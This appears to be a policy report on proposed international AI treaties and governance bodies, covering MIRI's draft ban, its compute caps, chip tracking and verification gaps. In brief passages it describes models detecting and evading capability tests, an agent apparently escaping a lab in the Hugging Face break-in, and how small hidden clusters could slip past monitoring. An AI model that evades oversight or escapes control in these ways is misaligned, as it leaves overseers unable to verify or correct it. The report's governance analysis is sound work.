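Glenn's article does not name a government that supports the plan. The observatory is the easiest part to start because it could begin with public information and would not need a treaty. A problem for certification is that a model may detect when it is being tested.

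A treaty on AGI would also have to define AGI. Glenn's definition includes a system's ability to edit its own code and become more and more intelligent. If a treaty used this definition, a developer could argue that a very capable model was not AGI because it couldn't rewrite itself. Singapore's broader term, "autonomous systems", avoids this problem but would cover many harmless products.

### Whether a vague treaty is worth having

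Critics usually complain that the duties in framework conventions are too vague and that precise ones come too late. The Council of Europe's convention supports this complaint. During the negotiations, civil society groups warned that without enforceable rights the treaty could become only a declaration of principles. More than two years after it opened for signature, it has neither strict duties nor a working conference of the parties.

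AI also changes faster than the ozone layer or the climate. Even if governments moved as quickly as they did on ozone, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would, on METR's trend, double more than ten times between the convention and the first limits, an increase of over a thousandfold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but limits that suited the models of 2028 might be useless by 2032.

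A vague treaty could even do harm by letting governments claim credit for acting, which would reduce the pressure on them to do more. Jimoh's description of the present convention makes this a reasonable worry.

Supporters can reply that states will not currently agree to strict duties. A treaty that capped or banned AGI development would not help if the countries with leading developers stayed out. States that refuse limits today may still agree to share information, report incidents and meet regularly. If an accident then changed their minds, they would already have a secretariat, a group of experts and a set of procedures. Something similar happened with ozone. States adopted the convention two months before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and they adopted the protocol a little over two years after that report.

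The ozone treaties also suggest how to make a framework faster. States could start negotiating a protocol at once, before the convention enters into force, and let the parties update technical limits by vote. They could also apply the treaty provisionally before ratification, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which governed much of world trade on that basis for 47 years.

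The parties to the existing convention could one day add such a protocol on the most capable models, because the convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. But they would first have to bring the convention into force, and as things stand they would negotiate the protocol without the United States or China.

The supporters have the better argument when a convention creates a working institution within a year or two. Their argument fails if the institution has to wait years for ratifications, because the framework then shares the main fault of a strict treaty, which is not being there when states need it. Singapore's proposal is too undeveloped to judge by this standard, and the Council of Europe's convention has not yet met it.

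### The convention and the six questions

These answers are for the Council of Europe's convention, the only one of the four with signatories.

1. It will bind the states that ratify it, and the EU. Companies will have duties only under national or EU law.
2. It covers a system's whole life, from design to retirement. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
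3. States must apply seven principles, provide remedies, and make sure that someone assesses and reduces risks. They can often do this with measures they already have, and they choose how to deal with private companies.
4. Each state needs its own supervisory body. The conference of the parties will review how states carry out the convention, but it has no power to inspect developers.
5. The convention provides no fines or court. The parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a company would face only the penalties in its own country's law.
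6. The United States signed in 2024 but is unlikely to ratify soon. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

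## Treaties that would cap or ban AGI development

Some campaigners want a treaty that sets firm limits from the start, whereas framework conventions leave them for later. Such a treaty could cap the computing power used to train any model, or ban AGI and superintelligence outright. Governments have not started negotiating one, but some politicians want national bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026, according to the campaigner Andrea Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The bill would prohibit superintelligence in the UK and require the government to champion a worldwide ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the US. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has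 also called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### The case for prohibition

Miotti, who founded the non-profit ControlAI, argued for a treaty in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He says that developers grow AI models from data instead of programming them line by line, so they don't know how the models work inside, and that research on controlling AI is falling further behind AI's capabilities. In his view, a superintelligence with its own objectives could overpower any country's security forces. Even if a scientist found a way to align it, a company could go ahead without using that method. He concludes that only an international ban would be enough.

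The most detailed version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. The survey measures opinion, though, and most respondents put the chance below 10%.

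MIRI wants the ban in place before the danger is obvious because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control use as well as training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. The ban would also have to be global. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

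In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt argues that countries could agree because none would gain from losing control of its own military systems. He also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. A treaty could meet that condition, which no company can meet alone.

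### The 2023 draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of such a treaty. States would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. They would also ban AGI and superintelligence by name, for civilian and military purposes, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

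The draft leaves most of the verification for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to check compliance. Miotti expected better algorithms to let developers do more with less compute, and the draft addresses this by lowering the thresholds, without restricting research.

The 2023 draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit numbers or smaller, so a literal reading would leave out most of that training. The draft also bans the possession and use of systems above the cap, which would have meant switching off some models that the public was already using.

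### Training limits in the 2025 draft

MIRI's draft has 15 articles with commentary. It is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would stop progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research. It sets limits on training compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance and obtain approval |
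| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have prohibited training Grok 4, which used about 500 times the ban's threshold, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

MIRI's draft, unlike the 2023 one, lets people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap and published the weights of many of them, so no treaty could recall every copy. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving these models.

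For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to give inspectors access to its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, even if the developer were a Paris start-up training a modest language model. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

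MIRI defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability. MIRI's draft treaty therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above its compute limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors only need to measure compute.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training depend on limits on hardware. MIRI would let people own up to 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, or the equivalent, without registering them. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000. Suppose each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers:

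16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about 5 years

The same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins, in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that reaching the cap would take only two years, because they assume the owner uses 8-bit numbers at half the chips' rated speed. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so two years is the safer figure for a treaty negotiator.

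Ten owners who pooled their chips over the internet could in theory reach the cap in six months instead of the five years one owner would need. The draft would treat their chips as one cluster and require them to register it, but inspectors would have to find ten small rooms rather than one large one.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed cap would therefore admit 27 times as much effective compute after three years:

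10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, measured by the efficiency of today's methods

To keep models at the same level of ability, the cap would have to fall to 10^24 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The 16 unregistered chips could reach it in 67 days. To make reaching the cap take five years again, the treaty would have to lower the number of chips people could own without registering from 16 to 0.6. Soon it would have to cover ordinary consumer computers. MIRI doubts anyone could monitor these, and also considers monitoring them morally undesirable.

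Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A conference that met once a year could easily change a threshold too late. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in urgent cases, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it.

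### Finding and watching the chips

Each state would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s on its territory and either move it to a declared site or register it at one. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. They would need approval before transferring any, and inspectors would supervise the destruction of broken ones so that nobody could secretly repair them.

A treaty would be easier to enforce because a few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could track new chips from the factories to the data centres. Countries would have a good reason to join, because members could buy chips freely from one another and non-members would normally get none.

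Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Sixteen H100s need only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

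At the same speed as before, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the 10^24 cap in 29 days, but it would need about 40 years to match the training of Grok 4. Tracking chips could therefore prevent secret training on the scale of today's largest models, but it would be a poor way to enforce the much lower cap in the draft. It would also become less effective as algorithms improved.

Many chips are already missing from official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The draft treaty's deadlines also look optimistic. Article V gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones.

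After finding a data centre, inspectors would need to know what its chips were doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, install cameras, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

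Inspecting data centres would raise security problems, because foreign inspectors would enter buildings that hold trade secrets and perhaps military data. The draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites, which are also where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

### Why research is harder to watch

Better algorithms would undermine any fixed cap, so the 2025 draft also restricts research. States would have to stop work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips or training across scattered computers. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

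Developing a new AI method leaves far less evidence than running a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight is half the number MIRI would let anyone own without registering, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters this small.

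But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which are worth pursuing. The number of people who can advance the field is also fairly small, probably in the tens of thousands. The draft would allow inspectors to interview them and track where they work.

Scher lists 28 methods for checking or supporting a research ban and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could pay informants and offer their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

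For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They could also examine every large training run for unfamiliar techniques. A secret team might still invent a better algorithm, but it couldn't use the algorithm in the big registered data centres without showing it to inspectors.

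Several other methods are weak. Signed promises from employees would not stop someone determined to cheat, and scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening people. Inspectors could test new models for unexplained gains in ability, but models may detect the tests, and people running a secret project would not submit their models at all.

A ban would also discourage people from attempting the research. Scher guesses that making it illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 27-fold gain in efficiency would take 30 years instead of three, so even a ban that some people evaded could cause a long delay.

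The estimate assumes that people still do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of it within several years. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so there would be no human experts to interview or persuade to talk. This is a strong argument for governments to act early if they want to act.

### Who would decide

MIRI's draft would put an Executive Council in charge. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add others. The council would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and keep the technical rules up to date. The US and Chinese governments would also verify compliance through their own intelligence agencies.

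The council makes decisions by consensus, so either government could block them. The council could also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. This arrangement might be necessary to get both powers to join, but India, Japan and the EU countries would have to accept rules that they couldn't change.

The veto also affects inspections. A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval needs consensus, and nothing in the draft bars a council member from voting on an inspection of its own territory. The United States and China, the countries most capable of cheating, could therefore each block challenge inspections on their own territory. Routine monitoring would still cover their declared data centres, but not secret sites.

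### Breaches and withdrawal

A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers and bombing data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

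This is the most dangerous part of the draft. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not accept that training a model counts as one. A country that never joined the treaty would also not have agreed to refrain from retaliating. If it had nuclear weapons, an attack meant to prevent a catastrophe could lead to nuclear war.

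MIRI replies that states already behave this way and that clear rules would limit them. In June 2025, for example, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. The draft requires an attack to be proportionate and to stop when the threat ends. But the council needs consensus to act, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack had broken these rules.

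A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These conditions might work for a small country, but a US president who had decided to leave would be unlikely to comply. MIRI suggests that the two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, although its draft does not require them.

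### Nuclear and chemical weapons

MIRI took much of its text from two arms control treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the others give them up in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the civilian facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

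| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | MIRI's AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Little, as many ingredients have civilian uses | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| What inspectors can check | Nuclear material and the sites that handle it | Declared stockpiles and chemical plants | Declared data centres, and research only indirectly |
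| What members gain | Civilian technology and fewer nuclear-armed neighbours | The same ban on their rivals, and easier trade in chemicals | The same ban on their rivals, and access to chips |
| Who enforces | The UN Security Council, after a report from the IAEA | Member states, and the Security Council in grave cases | The United States and China, or any member acting alone |

Advanced AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that few countries can produce them and the factories are conspicuous. The IAEA monitors over 700 facilities using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so continuous inspection of a few hundred data centres looks feasible. But the agency has for decades used 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, while the compute needed for a dangerous AI may shrink by two-thirds every year. Model weights are also a file, so a thief could copy them, which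 is impossible with plutonium.

The chemical treaty's demands are closer to those of an AI ban, because the strongest countries have to give up the weapon too. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But most armies had come to see chemical weapons as not very useful, so countries lost little by giving them up, whereas the United States and China expect advanced AI to make them richer and stronger.

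Both treaties have also been hard to enforce when inspectors found a problem and powerful states disagreed. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions did not stop its programme. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. Russia blocked action in the Security Council, and the OPCW's members eventually suspended Syria's voting rights. Any member of the chemical treaty can request a challenge inspection, which the accused country can't refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

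The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely credited with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it. The world has so far survived these failures. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right that a single superintelligence could end humanity, an AI treaty would have to stop every attempt to build one. If the danger is instead a series of smaller disasters, a treaty that only made them rarer would still be well worth having.

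### Objections to a ban

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The same system that could design a deadly virus might help develop a universal vaccine, and a ban could prevent both. MIRI accepts that its plan would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The plan would allow specialised AI for medicine, but nobody knows how many of the benefits would require a more general system.

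If AGI would prevent a million deaths a year, a one-year delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost by waiting. A 20-year ban would have to lower it by 0.25 percentage points. If the risk were 10%, that would be only a fortieth of it. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a ban, and any chance that AI might prevent other catastrophes, which would weaken it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether 10% is a reasonable estimate.

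The *Persuasion* reply argues that there is no realistic basis for expecting a sudden transition to runaway superintelligence, and favors rules for testing and approving the more powerful systems. If AGI is decades away, a ban now would sacrifice many years of useful progress to prevent something that nobody was about to build. The ban might also collapse before the danger arrived. MIRI's best answer is that waiting makes a ban harder to enforce, because chips spread and algorithms improve. That supports registering chips now, which is much less of a burden than stopping research and keeps the option of a ban open.

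Others worry that a law-abiding country would stop development while a rival continued in secret and gained a decisive lead. MIRI considers this incentive to cheat illusory, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would destroy the cheating country too. But a leader who believed that his own scientists had solved alignment would still see a reason to cheat. The treaty therefore needs inspections that people who disagree about the danger would find convincing, and such inspections do not yet exist for research.

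A treaty might also concentrate power in its enforcers, the United States and China, which would control the world's supply of AI chips, read other countries' training code and keep lists of researchers. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression. MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But they could control it only if someone had aligned it, which MIRI thinks is unlikely with present methods. Giving other countries a vote and letting an independent court hear complaints would be safer, but the United States and China might then refuse to join.

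MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not exist. Even Singapore, which wants a UN convention on AI safeguards, has not asked for a pause. MIRI suggests starting with secure communication channels between the US and China. The two governments would then notify each other of large training runs and try out inspection methods before accepting any limits. These early steps would be useful even to a government that never agreed to the ban.

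### MIRI's draft and the six questions

1. It would bind the states that joined, which would have to impose its limits on companies, universities and their own armed forces. It would also authorise action against states that stayed out.
2. It would apply before training begins, and to research and chip production earlier still. A model that a company trained only for internal use would have no exemption.
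3. States would have to ban training above 10^24 FLOP, supervise training above 10^22 FLOP, register large chip clusters, and stop research that would advance general AI.
4. The technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and national intelligence agencies would check. The United States and China could each block a challenge inspection.
5. A breach could lead to closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, a military attack. Companies and researchers would face penalties under national law.
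6. The draft depends on the United States and China leading it. Neither has agreed to do so.

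## International bodies and voluntary commitments

Governments that won't negotiate a cap or a ban have still created international bodies and signed non-binding texts. Between August 2025 and November 2026, they set up two UN bodies on AI, issued two declarations on the most capable models and started a dialogue between the United States and China. Six American companies also signed an accord with the White House, but neither the accord nor the governments' measures give developers new legal duties.

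### What a body can do without binding rules

The easiest task for an international body is assessing evidence. Governments disagree about how dangerous AGI would be, and few have staff who can judge the danger. A shared report at least gives them the same facts to argue about. Such a report may also matter in court, because a government that has received an official warning can't easily claim that a threat to life was unforeseeable.

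Standards can spread without penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel, and states must notify it when they depart from one. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), this openness led nearly every state to adopt the standards. But the duty to notify comes from a treaty, so a voluntary AI body could only ask states to explain departures from its standards.

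Sharing incident reports helps because a dangerous fault may look like a fluke in any one country. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI agent causes one serious incident every 20 months in each of 20 countries. Each government would see an isolated accident unless they pooled their reports, in which case they would see one incident a month with the same cause.

An international body can also test models if developers give it access. Several governments' testing institutes, including the American and British ones, already work together in an international network. These institutes still depend largely on developers' consent, as METR's researchers did when they investigated OpenAI.

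International bodies' strongest tool is to make access to money or markets conditional on compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, issues recommendations that are not legally binding and publishes lists of countries with serious shortcomings. Banks treat business with those countries as risky, so governments often change their laws to get off the lists. This works on countries that depend on foreign banks more than those banks depend on them. With AI, by contrast, other countries mostly depend on the United States, because they want access to American models.

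### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write an annual report assessing existing research on AI's benefits and risks, but they do not tell governments which policies to adopt. They have no right to inspect a company or demand its records.

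The panel presented a preliminary report at the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the report's evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. The panel's September brief on loss of control came out ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which is fast for a UN body.

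The Global Dialogue is a meeting rather than an organisation. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the one in Geneva drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced a child safety pledge there, along with a fund for AI, a network to help countries build expertise, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. These could do a lot of good, but they wouldn't restrain anyone building AGI.

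In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favour. In September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Yet three days later his government announced an AI dialogue with China. The United States therefore seems to object to bodies it can't control rather than to all international talks.

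Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped create both UN bodies, told Stokel-Walker that he expected no material change at the UN in the short run. The first chance to review the two bodies' mandates, and perhaps strengthen them, comes in 2027 or 2028. Member states can propose a new resolution at any time, but Oweke calls persuading the US government to invest in the UN "an extremely uphill task".

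He also criticised AI companies for asking governments to act together but failing to take part meaningfully at the UN. That has begun to change. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have people on a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards for testing models.

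Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the UN to do only what national governments can't. She thinks detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them is a realistic goal. This seems the best use of the UN's broad membership. A hospital in Lima could learn of a problem from a report from Nairobi, even if the United States had signed no agreement. The report would be much more useful, though, if the developer had to explain what went wrong.

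### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres called for an international framework to manage AI risks, backed by credible and independent oversight, and warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). He asked governments to make their safety assessments comparable, agree on terms, share lessons from serious incidents, and build capacity to test AI systems in local conditions, but he did not want one set of rules for every country.

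Without comparable assessments, if one institute finds that a model completes 40% of its hacking tasks and another finds 60%, nobody can tell whether the model or the tasks differed. Testing in local conditions also matters, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

WAM reported no binding agreement from the summit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to do any of this.

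### Four texts from the autumn of 2026

Governments and companies produced four other texts within seven weeks of one another.

| | Who signed or agreed | Main promises or requests | Checks | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing before release, shared incident reports, and a possible new institution | None | United States, China, United Kingdom, France |
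| US-China dialogue, 25 September | The two governments | A channel for AI incidents and further talks | None announced | Every other government, and all companies |
| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states, ten companies and several civil society groups | Independent evaluation, incident alerts, ways to shut models down, and clearer liability | Outside evaluators, whose access depends on the companies | United States, China, United Kingdom, Japan, the EU |

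#### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the first text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and access for independent evaluators. However, a company can't make its own testing legally mandatory, and no signatory promised to pass a law.

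The leaders' most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders specified no thresholds. States would have to agree on them before the institution could use them to decide when to convene.

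Stubb would personally prefer a UN body like the nuclear inspectorate, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. He and Støre also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, hoping that the United States and China would eventually join.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks they have misunderstood the problem. In his view, society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the US government could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

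Spielkamp is right that enforcement can start sooner than a new institution can be set up. But hacking laws usually punish people who break in on purpose, and no human directed the individual steps at Hugging Face. Prosecutors might need a new offence for developers who let a dangerous system escape. European law also has little power over a model that nobody offers in Europe.

#### The Paris Call

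President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, on 9 November. The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026) opens with the signatories' shared interest in, and responsibility for, developing advanced AI that is safe, secure and useful. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026).

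The promises are more specific than those in the Finnish-led call. An earlier report, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), sets them out:

- Developers will publish the known risks of their models, give qualified outsiders the means to evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.
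- The signatories will pool the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a public repository and improve early warnings of serious incidents, including loss of control.

The repository could be the most useful item because everyone could see if an entry was missing. If nine companies published their results on cyberattacks and the tenth did not, customers and journalists would ask why. However, someone has to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and a developer could be tempted to label its worst results that way. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué also includes no timetable or sanctions.

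US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, British prime minister Andy Burnham and Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi took part, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) does not list their countries among the signatories. It also lists no EU officials among the participants, although the EU already has binding rules on the subject. Takaichi said that states could supervise models in different ways. Burnham plans to give AI a prominent place in the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

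A broader text at an earlier Paris summit attracted far more states. In February 2025, 61 countries, including China and India, called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The US and UK refused to sign even this text, and US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. China's willingness to sign a general statement about ethics is weak evidence of whether it would let outsiders evaluate its models.

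#### Making a promise a condition of sale

Macron also wants binding rules. In an interview published the same day, he discussed a separate charter on children's safety, under which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic would agree in principle to have their models audited and certified before they reached children. According to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), he said France would push for European regulation and urge the United States, Canada and others to follow. He called this the beginning of regulation for frontier AI.

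An EU law requiring certification before sale would turn a voluntary promise into a condition of market access. It would go further than the AI Act, which lets developers release general-purpose models without permission. Macron's remarks on certification concerned children, so applying it to the risks in the Paris Call would extend the idea. Inspectors who tested whether a chatbot harms teenagers would learn very little about whether an agent could escape.

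France can't easily do this alone, because member states must notify the Commission of draft rules on online services, as Clubic's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* explains. Aguirre's broader proposal is for every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The development licence would also cover models that companies use only internally.

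#### The White House accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A board committee could make directors ask questions that engineers competing with other companies would rather avoid. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own safety policy.

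But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor who found a serious fault could tell the company's board, but the accord would give no public authority the power to stop the model. Auditors also tend to check whether a company follows its own procedures, even if those procedures are weak.

The US government has other ways to make companies comply. Its export order against Anthropic in June took two models offline within hours. The accord might influence companies more than its wording suggests, because they know what the government can do if relations break down. This gives companies a reason to please the government, but doing so may or may not make them safer.

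#### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US-China dialogue is the only one of the four arrangements that includes both leading AI powers. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

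An incident channel could prevent a disaster even if it never led to a rule. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and disabled a Chinese power station, officials in Beijing might assume that the US government had attacked them and prepare to strike back. A quick and credible explanation could stop them from retaliating. The channel would work only if the Americans knew about the escape, but in July OpenAI took about a week to notice suspicious activity.

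Talks of this kind sometimes lead to law. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban in August. But they had been negotiating the ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both. The two governments have announced no negotiations on limits for AI.

### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Völkerrechtsblog, China was the first major power to formally propose such an institution. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters and stressed cooperation and help for developing countries. A year later, Völkerrechtsblog was still discussing what legal form the organisation should take.

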